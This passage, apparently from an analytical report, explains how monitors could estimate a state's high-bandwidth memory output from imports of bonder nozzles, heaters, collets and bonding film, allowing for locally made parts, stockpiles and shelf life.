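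Calibrating at a plant in a cooperative country may be easier, but a ratio from a Korean line would apply to a Chinese one only if both used the same models of nozzle and bonder and had similar dies, settings, cleaning and yields. If only the yields differed, inspectors could use the Korean figure for part life and measure the Chinese yield separately. Differences in settings are harder to correct for because they can change part life many times over.

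A state that knew when the calibration would take place could also distort it. If it replaced nozzles every 100,000 cycles while inspectors were present and every 200,000 after they left, the monitor would estimate half the true output. Repeat visits at short notice would make this harder to keep up. Examining the discarded nozzles would also help, because half the usual wear would suggest that the factory was replacing them early.

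### Comparing two parts

Counting both heaters and nozzles gives two estimates of the same bond cycles. Suppose the plant used 25 heaters with a mean life of 460,000 cycles each. That gives 11.5 million cycles, compared with 11.4 million from the 57 nozzles. If each mean life is uncertain by 30% and the two errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates reduces the error in the number of cycles from about 31% to 22%. When the errors in q and y₂ are included, the error in the number of stacks falls from 33% to 25%.

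The gain is modest because both estimates use the same q, y₂ and H. The two parts can give the same number of cycles even if the monitor's figure for stacking yield is wrong by half. The errors in the part lives may also be correlated. For example, a gentler temperature setting could make both nozzles and heaters last longer than the monitor assumes, and the two estimates would then match even though both were too low.

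Estimates from different parts can be more informative when they disagree. If the estimate from heater orders were 23 million cycles and the one from nozzle orders only 11.4 million, the factory might have started cleaning its nozzles, or its heaters might be failing early. The monitor should investigate before averaging the two, because an average would hide the problem. On a TC-NCF line, film is a good third measure.

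### Checking against the number of bonders

Finally, the monitor can check whether the factory's machines could have done the work. The largest number of bond cycles they can complete is

C_max = B × v × h

where B is the number of bonders, v is the number of cycles each completes in an hour and h is the number of hours it runs in the period. With four bonders at 500 cycles an hour for 7,000 hours a year (all assumed), the invented plant could complete 14 million cycles. The 11.4 million from the nozzle count would be 81% of that, which is high but possible.

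This check can also narrow the range and set an upper limit on the estimated part life. At q = 0.95 and a stacking yield of 70%, 14 million cycles would produce at most about 1.16 million working 8-high stacks, below the 1.8 million at the top of the uncalibrated range. If the plant had used 80 nozzles, their mean life could not have exceeded 175,000 cycles unless other machines did some of the work.

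These results depend on the hourly bonding rate, and published rates differ too much to settle it. Two heads that each took about 14 seconds per die would bond 500 dies an hour. At the 1,000 an hour that Besi advertises, the ceiling for four bonders doubles to about 2.3 million stacks and no longer narrows the range. At the 6,000 an hour reported for the Semes bonder, the ceiling would be about 14 million stacks. Suppliers also tend to advertise a machine's fastest rate rather than its average over a year of stoppages and product changes.

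Inspectors should therefore time the machines themselves. By watching a bonder for an hour, they would learn how long it takes per die and whether it presses the dies singly or in groups. The operating hours are harder to establish, but maintenance logs and electricity records would help.

The same arithmetic can test a forecast. 林 relays a Morgan Stanley estimate that China's HBM3E output in 2027 will be enough for about 800,000 AI accelerators. Assuming four to eight stacks per accelerator, that is 3.2 million to 6.4 million stacks. The upper figure is close to what CXMT could make in a year from the 30,000 wafers a month that Wang and colleagues forecast. With 8-high stacks and a stacking yield of 70%, China would need 37 million to 73 million bond cycles. That would require 11 to 21 bonders at 3.5 million cycles a year each, and about 180 to 370 nozzles at 200,000 cycles each.

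## Checking whether parts are being made locally

If a plant starts buying some of its nozzles from a local workshop, its foreign orders fall while its output stays the same. The plant in the earlier example uses 57 nozzles a year to make about a million working stacks. If local nozzles do two-thirds of the bonding, the plant orders only 19 from abroad, and the monitor's estimate falls to about 330,000 stacks.

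This error is the same whether the local nozzles are good or bad. Suppose they last 100,000 cycles, half as long as the imported ones. The factory then needs 76 local nozzles to do the work of 38 imported ones, but it still orders 19 from abroad. A monitor who saw all 95 and assumed the longer life for each would make the opposite mistake and estimate almost 1.7 million stacks. The correct formula uses a separate life for each make:

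N = (U₁ × L₁ + U₂ × L₂) × y₂ / H

where U₁ and L₁ are the number and mean life of the imported nozzles, and U₂ and L₂ are those of the local ones. With the figures above, it gives the true output of about a million.

The monitor therefore needs to know whether an HBM line uses local parts, and an announcement doesn't show that. 德邦科技 (2026), a Chinese maker of packaging adhesives known in English as Darbond, set aside 112 million yuan for a plant to make 35 tonnes of chip-packaging materials a year. It had spent 50,000 yuan when it ended the project in January 2026 and moved the remaining money elsewhere, so the project added none of the announced 35 tonnes to Chinese supply.

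### Parts that fit and parts that last

A competent workshop could measure an imported nozzle and copy its mounting, outline and vacuum holes fairly quickly, which is enough for the copy to fit. Testing whether the copy is as durable takes much longer. In the example plant, each bond head completes about 1.4 million cycles a year, so a nozzle that lasts 200,000 cycles takes about seven weeks to wear out, and a heater that lasts 460,000 cycles takes about four months. The factory would have to test several of each because individual parts vary.

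How well a copied part works often depends on its material. The vendor Millice says in a product sheet that its ceramic pick-up nozzles clog less than stainless steel ones and so need less cleaning. A steel copy could fit the machine and still cause more stoppages. Orte, the collet maker listed by IPROS, blames sticky rubber for dies that stay on the collet, and says its own low-stick rubber reduces these errors almost to zero. A competitor could copy the shape of an Orte collet without knowing how to make the rubber.

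Poor yield costs far more than the part itself. A nozzle that bonds 200,000 dies helps build 25,000 stacks of eight, so if a locally made copy lowers the stacking yield by one percentage point, the factory loses 250 stacks, or $75,000 at an assumed $300 a stack. Factories have little reason to risk that loss for a cheaper nozzle while they can import good ones, but they may accept it if they can't, so export controls on a part make copies more likely.

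A poorly made local part can also raise orders for other parts. If local nozzles reduced the plant's stacking yield from 70% to 60%, the plant would need 17% more bond cycles to make the same million stacks. It would use 17% more film and about 29 heaters a year instead of 25. A monitor who still assumed a 70% yield would overestimate output from imported heaters and underestimate it from imported nozzles.

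New suppliers also have to pass customers' tests. *国产替代核心部件，百舸争流加速崛起* (2022), a Chinese broker's report on parts for chipmaking equipment, lists demanding raw materials, difficult finishing and long, complicated certification among the obstacles for Chinese newcomers. It also says the leading suppliers of a single type of part often hold 80% to 90% of the market. The report is four years old and covers all chip equipment, so it is little evidence of how much progress Chinese makers of bonder parts have made since.

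### Collets, ejector needles and nozzles

Rubber collets are probably the easiest of these parts to replace with local versions. The maker molds or cuts a small piece of ordinary industrial rubber with an even face and vacuum holes. The rubber must not stick or leave marks. Any country with a large chip-packaging industry will have firms that can do this, and a factory can try a new collet cheaply because it already changes them often.

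Ejector needles are about as easy to make. They need hard metal, equal lengths and smooth, consistently shaped tips, which are routine requirements for a precision machine shop. A factory would still have to check that new needles don't crack dies 50 microns thick. *Wuxi Wewin Electronic Equipment Co., Ltd*, a profile from the trade association SEMI, describes a Chinese supplier of needles, nozzles and wire-bonding tips that joined SEMI in 2014. It lists no customers, and the nozzles could be for ordinary die bonders.

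Nozzles for TC bonders are harder to make because they have to stay flat to within about a micron while they heat up and press on the die. Raw material is unlikely to be the obstacle, since China has large producers of single-crystal silicon carbide and synthetic diamond. Chinese firms can also machine hard ceramics. Shanghai YiNGUAN Semiconductor Technology's *Vacuum Chuck* page offers custom-made, very flat plates of silicon carbide, silicon nitride or aluminium nitride for bonding equipment. A vacuum chuck holds a workpiece flat by suction, much as a nozzle holds a die. But the page doesn't show that any HBM maker uses the chucks, and a chuck may go through far fewer heating cycles than a nozzle.

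The example plant needs only about one nozzle a week, which a university workshop could supply. A state willing to accept shorter nozzle life and the loss of some stacks could probably replace imported nozzles within months. Replacing them without lowering yield would take longer.

### Heaters, film and molding compound

A ceramic heater is harder to make because it combines ceramic, a metal heating circuit and often a temperature sensor in one thin plate, which can crack if these materials expand even slightly differently. A copy might heat a die correctly at first but fail after a tenth of the usual life.

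There appears to be no public evidence that an HBM line uses a Chinese-made pulse heater. Chinese packaging firms may instead be buying from Korea. 미코 (2026), a Korean ceramics company called MiCo in English, told investors in May that it was supplying major packaging firms in Greater China, which includes Taiwan, so the buyers may not be on the mainland. A monitor who collected only the older Japanese suppliers' sales records would miss these heaters, even though they are all imported.

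NCF is probably the hardest item to replace well. Its maker has to coat it evenly to within a micron and needs a resin that hardens within seconds without trapping bubbles. The closest Chinese products are die-attach films, which glue chips down but don't have to let solder joints form through them. In its annual report for 2025, 德邦科技 says its die-attach films have broken a foreign monopoly and reached small-batch delivery. The company lists chip underfill among its products at that stage, but not NCF.

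But once a Chinese firm had a good recipe, it could make enough film quickly. At the yields that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT, a million 8-high stacks a year need 5,800 m² of film, or about 18 kilometres of a strip 32 cm wide. A coating machine running at 5 metres a minute (an assumed speed) would produce that in 60 hours. Foreign film orders could fall from normal to zero within a few months of a local film passing its tests, so the monitor couldn't rely on a slow decline as a warning.

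Whether molding compound is likely to be made locally depends on the grade. 德邦科技 wrote in April 2026 that China's supply chain had become largely self-sufficient in molding compound, but that high-performance underfill and high-end bonding materials were still held up by technical problems and customer tests. The compound for MR-MUF is closer to the second group, since it has to flow through gaps only a few microns high without leaving voids.

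Evidence about a supplier's customers can easily mislead. Darbond names Tongfu Microelectronics among the packaging firms it works closely with, and Tom's Hardware's *Third Chinese company begins HBM memory production for AI processors* relays a Nikkei report that Tongfu was sending HBM samples to selected customers. This doesn't establish that Darbond's materials are in Chinese HBM, because Tongfu packages many kinds of chips, and the products Darbond supplies in volume are mainly dicing and grinding tapes, die-attach adhesives and thermal materials.

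The same caution applies to products described as suitable for HBM. In June 2026 Darbond agreed to buy 52.7% of a company that makes temporary bonding adhesive, which holds a wafer on a stiff carrier while the factory grinds it thin. Darbond says the adhesive can be used for HBM, flash memory, LEDs and several other products, but it doesn't say that an HBM maker has bought any.

### Chinese-made bonders

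A Chinese bonder would remove several foreign parts from the records at once, because its maker could design it around local nozzles, heaters and holders. Four bonders are enough for the example plant, so even a small batch of these machines could account for a lot of output that the records would miss.

In March 2025, 张帆 and 徒月婷 (2025), analysts at the broker Huaan Securities, put the Chinese share of key HBM equipment below 5%. Their list of Chinese bonder makers shows why it matters how far each product has progressed. Piotech had repeat orders for a hybrid bonder that joins whole wafers. Repeat orders are good evidence of use, but HBM in volume production doesn't use hybrid bonding. Another firm had shipped its first hybrid bonder for single dies. Quick Intelligent Equipment was still developing a TC bonder and expected to finish a prototype by mid-2025. A fourth company had a semi-automatic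 machine capable of thermocompression, but it handled wafers of at most 200 mm, and DRAM makers use 300 mm wafers.

In SEMI's *DongGuan Attach Point Intelligent Equipment Co.,LTD*, the company describes itself as the first in China to mass-produce die bonders for stacking ultra-thin memory chips, but the English version mentions only a "stack die bonder". Flash memory makers also stack thin chips, usually with glue and wires, so the machine may be unrelated to HBM.

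Chinese memory makers were still looking abroad for bonders at about the same time. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) cites Korean reports of a surge in interest from Chinese firms and puts Hanmi's share of the market for HBM3E bonders at 90%. Factories that bought those machines need parts that fit them, whoever makes the parts. But all this evidence is from early 2025, and a Chinese TC bonder could have entered production since then.

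### Foreign suppliers with plants in China

Some sales by foreign suppliers never appear in border records. Micro-Mechanics' Chinese plant, for example, can sell tools to local customers. The company's accounts would include those sales, but they don't show which tools the plant makes or how much of its output stays in China.

Resonac's plant in Nantong is a similar case, but a monitor could easily mistake its product for NCF. Resonac (2023) says its subsidiary there has made dicing die-bonding film since 2021. This film combines the tape that holds a wafer during cutting with the adhesive that later attaches the dies. Memory makers are its main users, so a search for Resonac, film and memory would find it. Still, the plant shows that Resonac can coat thin adhesive film in China. If Resonac moved NCF production there, Chinese imports of NCF could fall to zero while Resonac's sales stayed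 the same.

Other foreign companies have only sales offices. SEMI's *G.C MICRO TECHNOLOGY CO., LTD* describes a Taiwanese maker of rubber tips and ejector needles whose subsidiaries in Suzhou and Xiamen provide technical support and sell to customers. It doesn't mention production there. Tools sold through these subsidiaries would still cross the border, but probably as shipments within the company, so the customs declaration wouldn't name the final customer.

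Local production by foreign firms is easier to track than production by Chinese firms, because the foreign parent company usually has the records. An agreement could require Micro-Mechanics in Singapore or Resonac in Japan to report every subsidiary's sales. China might object that its law restricts the transfer of such data, so the agreement should settle this before a monitor depends on the figures.

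### Korea's replacement of imported heaters

Korea is a useful test of how long a capable industry takes to copy these parts, because it has the world's largest HBM makers, a strong ceramics industry and ample money. MiCo's parts division became a separate company, MiCo Ceramics, in 2020. In its profile, listed by SEMI, the company says it succeeded in making ceramic materials for chip equipment that Korea had mostly imported. The profile gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much of those imports the company replaced.

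Local production of the pulse heater took longer. According to MiCo's presentation of May 2026, Korea had imported all of its pulse heaters, and chipmakers wanted a local source because the foreign supplier charged high prices and responded slowly. MiCo worked with customers to develop the first Korean one. The Asia Business Daily's *Mico Expected to Grow Through Localization of Key TC Bonding Components* reported in January that Japan had been the main source, and that MiCo had already supplied equipment makers in Korea and abroad. MiCo was more cautious in May, saying that Korea's main equipment makers were still testing the heater.

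So the part had a customer abroad before it had passed its tests at home. The foreign buyers may have needed it for less demanding work than HBM, or may have had fewer alternatives, so a first sale doesn't show that a new heater matches the old one. MiCo's total sales rose from 27.7 billion won in 2023 to 61.1 billion won in 2025, but that total includes ceramic powder and other products, so it doesn't measure heater sales.

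Korean firms replaced Japanese bonders faster. Samsung used to buy most of its TC bonders from Toray and Shinkawa, but by July 2024 its subsidiary Semes had been gaining share after adapting its machine to TC-NCF, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Behind the HBM Competition, Their Own War'... TC Bonder Equipment Companies Clash*. TrendForce, citing The Chosun Daily, reports that Semes delivered nearly 100 TC bonders in a year. A monitor estimating Samsung's output from Japanese spare parts would probably have seen a decline while Samsung was expanding HBM production.

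### Korea's response to Japan's 2019 controls

In July 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of three materials to South Korea. They were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; fluorinated polyimide, which goes into flexible screens; and photoresists for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which are light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits on wafers.

Korean firms replaced much of the hydrogen fluoride they had imported from Japan within about two years. Soulbrain expanded its production of the high-purity liquid, and SK Materials began making the gas in 2020. By 2021, Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan had fallen to about a sixth of their level before the controls. Chip output did not fall with them, so an estimate of output based on those imports would have been too low by a factor of about six.

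EUV photoresist was much harder to replace. Korean chipmakers kept importing it and bought more from Belgium, where a joint venture of the Japanese company JSR makes it. Samsung reportedly didn't use a Korean EUV photoresist in mass production until late 2022, more than three years after the controls began, and then for only part of its needs. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023.

The purchases from Belgium show that one country's export records can be misleading. Japanese exports to Korea fell, but much of the drop was due to a new shipping route. A monitor would need to add up supply from every foreign source before concluding that a state had learned to make a material itself.

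NCF is more like photoresist than hydrogen fluoride, because NCF and photoresist are complex recipes that have to work with one customer's process, while hydrogen fluoride is a simple chemical that a supplier has to make very pure. If a Chinese firm started work on NCF when the US restricted HBM exports in December 2024 and took as long as the Korean firms did with photoresist, its film would enter volume production in about spring 2028. The date is only a rough guide, because the firm may have started earlier and a state that can accept low yields doesn't have to wait for film as good as Resonac's.

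### How to find local parts

Inspectors inside the factory can compare its discarded parts with foreign suppliers' records. If those suppliers shipped 19 nozzles and the scrap bin contains 95, the factory has another source or had a large stock, and makers' marks may show which. A laboratory can tell steel from silicon carbide and compare the rubber in two collets, although it may struggle to distinguish two good nozzles of the same ceramic.

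Without access, the monitor has to look for the local makers. Listed companies are the easiest to follow because they tell investors which products are in testing, small-batch delivery or volume production. Darbond's filings are detailed enough to show that it dropped a planned factory. But company filings rarely name the customer for a particular product, and small private workshops publish nothing. The state may also influence what a supplier reports. For example, China's national chip investment fund is Darbond's largest shareholder, with 10.85%.

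Orders for production equipment give some clues about whether heaters are being made locally. Makers of dense ceramics often use hot presses, furnaces that squeeze the material while they bake it, and a MiCo subsidiary sells them. If a firm that already works with bonder makers ordered a hot press, that would deserve attention, but it would not be proof because other industries also buy them.

### Which items are hard to copy and easy to count

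Parts used in large numbers give the most precise count, but they may also be the easiest to make locally. The table compares the items for a plant making a million working 8-high stacks a year.

| Item | Used per year | Hardest feature to copy | Best public evidence of Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber collet | 57 to 570, assuming lives of 200,000 to 20,000 cycles | Rubber that grips without sticking | Micro-Mechanics has a plant in China; use in HBM not shown |
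| Ejector needle | Unknown | Consistent tips that don't crack thin dies | On sale from Wuxi Wewin; use in HBM not shown |
| Nozzle | 57, assuming a life of 200,000 cycles | Flatness and life under heat | Similar ceramic parts on sale; use in HBM not shown |
| Ceramic heater | About 25 | A heating circuit that doesn't crack the ceramic | None found for HBM; some packagers in Greater China buy from MiCo |
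| NCF | 5,800 m² at the yields assumed for CXMT | Recipe and even thickness | None found; die-attach film in small batches |
| Molding compound | Tens of kilograms or more | Flow through very narrow gaps | Ordinary grades widely made; grade for HBM not shown |

A factory may use hundreds of collets, but local and foreign-owned plants in China can probably supply them all. Heaters are hard to copy, but a plant uses so few that chance variation makes the count imprecise. Nozzles are the best part to count if the monitor can see every supplier, but foreign orders alone are weaker evidence for nozzles than for the other two parts, because one workshop could make all the nozzles a plant needs.

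NCF is the exception. A factory uses thousands of square metres of it, the amount per wafer hardly varies, and the evidence suggests that very few firms can make it. On a TC-NCF line, foreign film orders should therefore remain useful for estimating output for longer than orders for any wear part. Heaters are the best backup there, because a state could learn to make film without learning to make heaters.

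An MR-MUF line has no equivalent, because it buys no film and may hardly wear out its heaters. That leaves collets and nozzles, which local firms could copy, and molding compound, whose orders are hard to tell apart from others. The liquid grade for HBM may be difficult to make, but Chinese firms already produce a lot of ordinary compound, so they are much closer to making the liquid grade than to making NCF. CXMT is more likely to use MR-MUF than TC-NCF, so a monitor of Chinese output would probably have to inspect the parts inside the factory.

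## Allowing for stockpiles and shelf life

A stockpile can hide production as a local workshop can, but only until it runs out. Suppose the example plant, which uses 57 nozzles a year to make a million working stacks, buys 171 in one year and none in the next two. A monitor who assumed that the plant used all its nozzles in the year it bought them would estimate three million stacks in the first year and none in the other two, although the plant made a million every year. The three-year total would be right, but it would be little help in enforcing an annual limit. If the plant bought the extra nozzles before the agreement began, the monitor might see only the years without orders.

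The material balance corrects for stockpiles only if the monitor knows the opening stock. Otherwise, the possible error depends on how many parts a state can usefully store, which depends on how long they remain usable.

### Ceramic, metal and rubber parts

Silicon carbide, diamond and tool steel hardly change in a dry box, so nozzles, tool holders and ejector needles should keep for decades. Heaters probably keep for many years too, if moisture doesn't corrode their contacts. The makers don't appear to publish storage limits, so these lifetimes are inferred from the materials, not measured.

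A nozzle fits only one size of die, so a change in die size can make it useless even if it hasn't aged. A state that stockpiled ten years' worth of nozzles would have to keep the same die size for ten years to use them all. It might accept that, or it might store blanks and cut them to shape later. Tool holders are safer to stockpile because they fit a model of bonder rather than a size of die.

Rubber ages in storage. The best storage figures for nitrile and Viton, two common collet rubbers, come from makers of vacuum cups, which lift objects in factories. FIPA's *Vacuum cups materials overview* gives six years for nitrile and ten for silicone and for fluoro-rubber, the family that includes Viton. Users can inspect older parts and keep the good ones longer. But FIPA warns that rubber less than 1.5 mm thick is more vulnerable to oxidation, and the face of a collet may be that thin. Piab's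 *Storage and handling guideline for suction cups and other rubber products* recommends using rubber parts within 24 months. A tip that handles dies 50 microns thick probably tolerates less hardening than a cup that lifts boxes, so a nitrile collet's shelf life may be closer to two years than six.

### Bonding film and molding compound

Film keeps for a much shorter time because its resin is already mixed with a hardener, and the two can react slowly until the factory uses the film. *Non-Conductive Film (NCF) Underfill* (Anzures, Morganelli and colleagues, 2016), a presentation from the chemical company Dow, describes coating a liquid mixture of resin, filler and hardener onto a plastic carrier and drying it.

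Henkel's data sheet *LOCTITE ABLESTIK NCF 218* (2018) gives the film a shelf life of 180 days at 5 °C. CAPLINQ's *LOCTITE ABLESTIK NCF 218* recommends this film for stacked memory, and CAPLINQ's *LOCTITE ABLESTIK NCF 234* gives the same shelf life for a sister product. Guino and Bai give a room-temperature life of six weeks before lamination and two weeks after it, so a factory can't build up a long reserve by laminating wafers early and storing them. NASA slides on chip packaging list the short life of coated dies as a drawback of NCF.

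Freezing doesn't solve the problem for this film. Henkel recommends storing it between −5 and +5 °C and warns that colder storage can harm it. Other formulations tolerate cold better. 3M gives a shelf life of 15 months at 2 °C or below for a frozen, electrically conductive bonding film, which is related to NCF but can't replace it.

Some underfill films also last longer once they are on the chip. AI Technology's *AIT Underfill Systems and Solutions* advertises 12 months at ambient temperature for chips that already carry its film, about 26 times the two weeks Henkel allows, but doesn't show that the film would work in HBM. Packaging may help too. *Barrier Film-Containing Format and the Use Thereof for Pre-Applied Underfill Film* (Horiguchi, Bai and colleagues, 2018) describes barrier layers that extend the life of underfill film for stacked chips. Resonac probably supplies nearly all TC-NCF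 lines, so the monitor would most need the figure for its film, which could be longer or shorter than Henkel's.

A factory can also use film after its expiry date, at some risk to yield. The resin stiffens as it reacts, and the bumps may no longer push through it. Anzures and colleagues tested a film that was stiff to begin with, and the metal pillars on a test chip with 36,000 connections didn't reach their pads. A state willing to lose some stacks might use film for a few months beyond its 180-day shelf life, but probably not for years.

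On an MR-MUF line, the material that expires is the molding compound, which contains its own hardener. Suppliers usually keep such compounds cold and guarantee them for months, not years. There appears to be no public shelf-life figure for the grade used in HBM. The shelf life of flux varies too much between products for a general figure to be useful.

### How much a state could store

At 11.4 million bond cycles a year, the example plant would use 57 of the longer-lived tool holders in ten years, few enough to fit in a cupboard. Even with the shorter-lived design, the plant would need only about 3,800.

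The table compares the largest stocks worth holding. The ten-year limit for parts that don't expire is arbitrary. The film figures are based on the shelf life Henkel gives and the yields that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT.

| Item | Used per year | How long it keeps | Largest useful stock | Working stacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool holder, longer-lived design | 5.7 | No known limit | 57 | 10 million |
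| Ceramic heater | About 25 | No known limit | About 250 | 10 million |
| Nozzle, assuming 200,000 cycles | 57 | No known limit, but fits one die size | 570 | 10 million |
| Nitrile collet, assuming 200,000 to 20,000 cycles | 57 to 570 | 2 to 6 years | 114 to 3,420 | 2 million to 6 million |
| NCF | 5,800 m² | 180 days | About 2,900 m² | 490,000 |

Shelf life, rather than storage space, limits how much film a factory can stockpile. Assuming the film and backing are 150 microns thick together, 2,900 m² has a volume of less than half a cubic metre. Even if the eight weeks at room temperature can be added to the 180 days in the refrigerator, a stockpile can cover less than eight months of use.

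Cost would hardly discourage a state from storing the other parts. Suppliers rarely publish prices, but at a deliberately high estimate of $5,000 each, a ten-year supply of holders, heaters and nozzles would cost about $4.4 million. One year's output of stacks would be worth $300 million at the $300 a stack assumed earlier.

Film orders are therefore much harder to distort than nozzle orders. A plant that began a year with a full cold store and ended it with an empty one would order only about half the film it used. Over three years, emptying the store would hide at most a sixth of the film used. But these limits depend on the shelf life. If NCF kept for 15 months, like 3M's film, a plant could run at full output for a year without ordering any.

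Film orders can also help explain a surge in orders for other parts. If nozzle orders triple while film orders stay level, the factory is probably hoarding nozzles or replacing them earlier. If both triple and stay high for more than six months, production has probably grown, because the factory has little reason to buy film that will expire before it can be used. On an MR-MUF line, the monitor would have to compare nozzle orders with orders for molding compound instead.

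### Hoarding before export controls

Chinese chipmakers have stored spare parts before. KrASIA's *China's SMIC stockpiles chip equipment to counter US restrictions*, a Nikkei Asia article from 2020, reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had bought more than a year's worth of consumable parts. Industry sources also said SMIC was working with other Chinese chipmakers on a shared reserve in a central warehouse. A monitor who inspected only one factory's stores would miss such a reserve.

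SMIC's published figures were only an indirect sign of stockpiling. The company raised its planned capital spending for 2020 from $3.1 billion to $6.7 billion, but capital spending mostly pays for machines and buildings, so the increase doesn't show how many spare parts it bought. Its co-chief executive had denied that the company was buying more because of a possible US clampdown.

Trade data was no clearer in early 2023, when China's chip industry expected Japan and the Netherlands to join the US controls. Pan's *Tech war* cites a person in the supply chain who said that a Beijing equipment firm had filled several large warehouses with materials and components, some of them not even on the US control list. Yet the latest customs figures showed that China had imported 35.3% fewer chipmaking machines in December than a year earlier. The two accounts are compatible because the customs figures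 covered the months before the reported buying and counted machines, not parts. They also show that a monitor relying on published statistics can be months behind.

China's imports of chipmaking equipment did surge later. They reached $4.3 billion in October 2023, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier, according to Cao's *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders*, which attributes the rise to stockpiling. Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar* reports that imports in the first seven months of 2024 were again well above the previous year's, and points to growing Chinese investment in chip production. Import totals don't show whether machines were bought for storage or for a new factory.

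A fall in orders is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that factories are using up their stockpiles, buying locally or making less. Fortune (2025) expected the rush for foreign equipment to ease partly because Beijing was encouraging firms to buy Chinese machines.

CXMT is the case closest to HBM production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) reports that the company stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the US to blacklist it. The report doesn't mention spare parts, but a firm that buys machines years ahead has good reason to buy nozzles and heaters with them. Each unused bonder can also supply a few spare parts, since technicians can take the holders and heaters out of its bond heads.

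There appears to be no public record of anyone hoarding wear parts for TC bonders. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because a stockpile of a few hundred small parts would not show up in any of the figures above.

### Stocks of finished HBM

States can also stockpile finished HBM. In August 2024, The Jakarta Post's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* reported that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying extra HBM since early that year. According to one source, China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

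The largest purchases came just before the US controls took full effect. The US announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China directly with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them between those dates. They put China's total from all suppliers at 13 million, more than six times the 2 million stacks they expected CXMT to make in 2026. If states negotiate an agreement in public, buyers would have similar warning, so a monitor should expect hoarding before it takes effect.

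Even 7 million stacks were hard to see in company accounts. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025) reports that Samsung's exports to China, including phones, televisions and displays as well as chips, rose by 53.9% in 2024 to 64.93 trillion won. At an assumed $300 each, 7 million stacks would account for only about an eighth of the rise. TrendForce's *Samsung & SK Hynix Post Strong 2024 Sales in China* (2025) relays two other explanations, that Chinese subsidies had encouraged people to replace old electronics and that manufacturers had stocked up on memory chips of all kinds because they feared new tariffs.

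The dip that followed also had more than one cause. The Korea Times (2025) reports that Samsung expected its memory business to slow in the first quarter of 2025, partly because of the export controls and partly because major customers were moving their orders to improved HBM.

Outsiders have struggled to tell when the stored HBM would run out. Patel and colleagues expected a shortage by the end of 2025. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* describes Huawei as relying mainly on stored Samsung memory, with less from SK hynix. Downing describes Huawei shipping unnamed HBM in November 2026, which could come from that stock, from smugglers or from Chinese makers. A monitor estimating Chinese HBM production from the number of processors sold would first have to determine where their memory came from.

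### Supplier records from before the agreement

The monitor can use suppliers' old sales records to estimate how many parts a factory might still have. It adds up all the parts shipped since the factory received its first bonder and subtracts what past production should have used. Suppose the example plant ran for three years before the agreement and suppliers shipped it 400 nozzles. It should have used 171, which leaves 229, enough for four million stacks.

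If nozzles lasted 30% longer than assumed, the plant would have used only about 132 and have 268 left. The monitor also has to know how much the plant made before the agreement. The state could exaggerate that figure to make the remaining stock look smaller.

The record of CXMT's orders should start no later than 2024, when Patel and colleagues say the company was stockpiling tools. A monitor who treated the last year before an agreement as normal could be badly misled. If the example plant bought 570 nozzles that year, its orders would suggest an output of ten million stacks, and when orders then fell to zero, the plant might appear to have closed.

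The monitored state doesn't have to consent to any of this if the suppliers are abroad, but the suppliers and their governments do.

### Counting and marking stocks

Inspecting the opening stock gives better evidence than calculating it, but inspectors need the state's permission to enter the stores. They would count the spares, record how many cycles the parts in the machines have already done, and visit any shared warehouse. They could also seal most of the spares and release a few at a time.

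Inspectors can confirm that a declared stock exists, but they can't show that no other stock exists. Nobody is likely to find 57 tool holders by searching a large industrial site, let alone a country. Inspectors should therefore compare the declared stock with the supplier records. If they calculate from the records that 229 nozzles are unused, and the state declares 60, they can ask about the other 169, which are enough for almost three million stacks.

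Serial numbers make a hidden stock harder to use. Suppliers could engrave them on new nozzles, heaters and holders without the state's consent, and inspectors could mark older parts during the first count. Any unmarked part later found in a bonder would have to come from a hidden stock or an unrecorded supplier. Inspectors could also tell from the number how long ago a part was shipped. If many scrapped nozzles had been delivered six years earlier, that would suggest the plant was drawing on a stockpile.

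Inspectors need access to the factory to read the numbers. A state could also copy them, or install its hidden parts only at a site that inspectors don't visit. Rubber tips are too soft and cheap for permanent numbers, although the metal shank of a collet could carry one. Film is easier to identify because the label on a roll normally shows a batch number and an expiry date.

### Exchanging worn parts for new ones

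Suppliers could also refuse to ship a new part until the factory returned a worn one. The number of parts in the country would then stay fixed, apart from those delivered with new machines, and each replacement would be for a part the factory had used. If the example plant returned 57 nozzles in a year, the monitor could estimate that it had made a million stacks without counting the parts in its stores.

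A plant could still hide some production by using parts it had secretly stockpiled before the agreement, but it could use up that stock only once. The supplier would count any worn parts the plant returned, and the plant would get no replacements for those it threw away. A hidden reserve of 57 nozzles could therefore hide one million stacks in total, not one million a year.

A laboratory outside the country could also examine the returned parts' serial numbers and signs of wear, which matters most when inspectors can't enter the factory. Without serial numbers, a workshop could make cheap imitations, scratch them and exchange them for good nozzles. The supplier would need a rule for parts that shatter. It could accept fragments that add up to most of the part's original weight, and allow a few losses each year.

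Suppliers can make exchange a condition of sale without the state's formal consent, but every foreign supplier would have to do so, since a factory would switch to one that didn't. Exchange also gives the state another reason to make parts at home, so on a TC-NCF line it would work best for heaters. On an MR-MUF line, it would depend on nozzles.

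## Deciding what a mismatch shows

Even after a monitor allows for stockpiles and local parts, the estimate will almost never equal the output a state declares. The meaning of the gap depends on the monitor's task. At a declared plant, where inspectors can count the spares and time the bonders, the task is to find out whether the plant makes more stacks than the state declares. If the plant is undeclared, the monitor has to detect it from outside.

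### Alarm levels for a declared plant

Suppose a plant declares one million stacks a year and makes 1.3 million. The monitor has to choose an alarm level, an estimate above which it will treat the declaration as suspect. A low level catches more cheating, but it also flags honest plants whose nozzles happened to wear out early. Because the errors in the estimate multiply, a suitable formula is

A = D × e^(k × σ)

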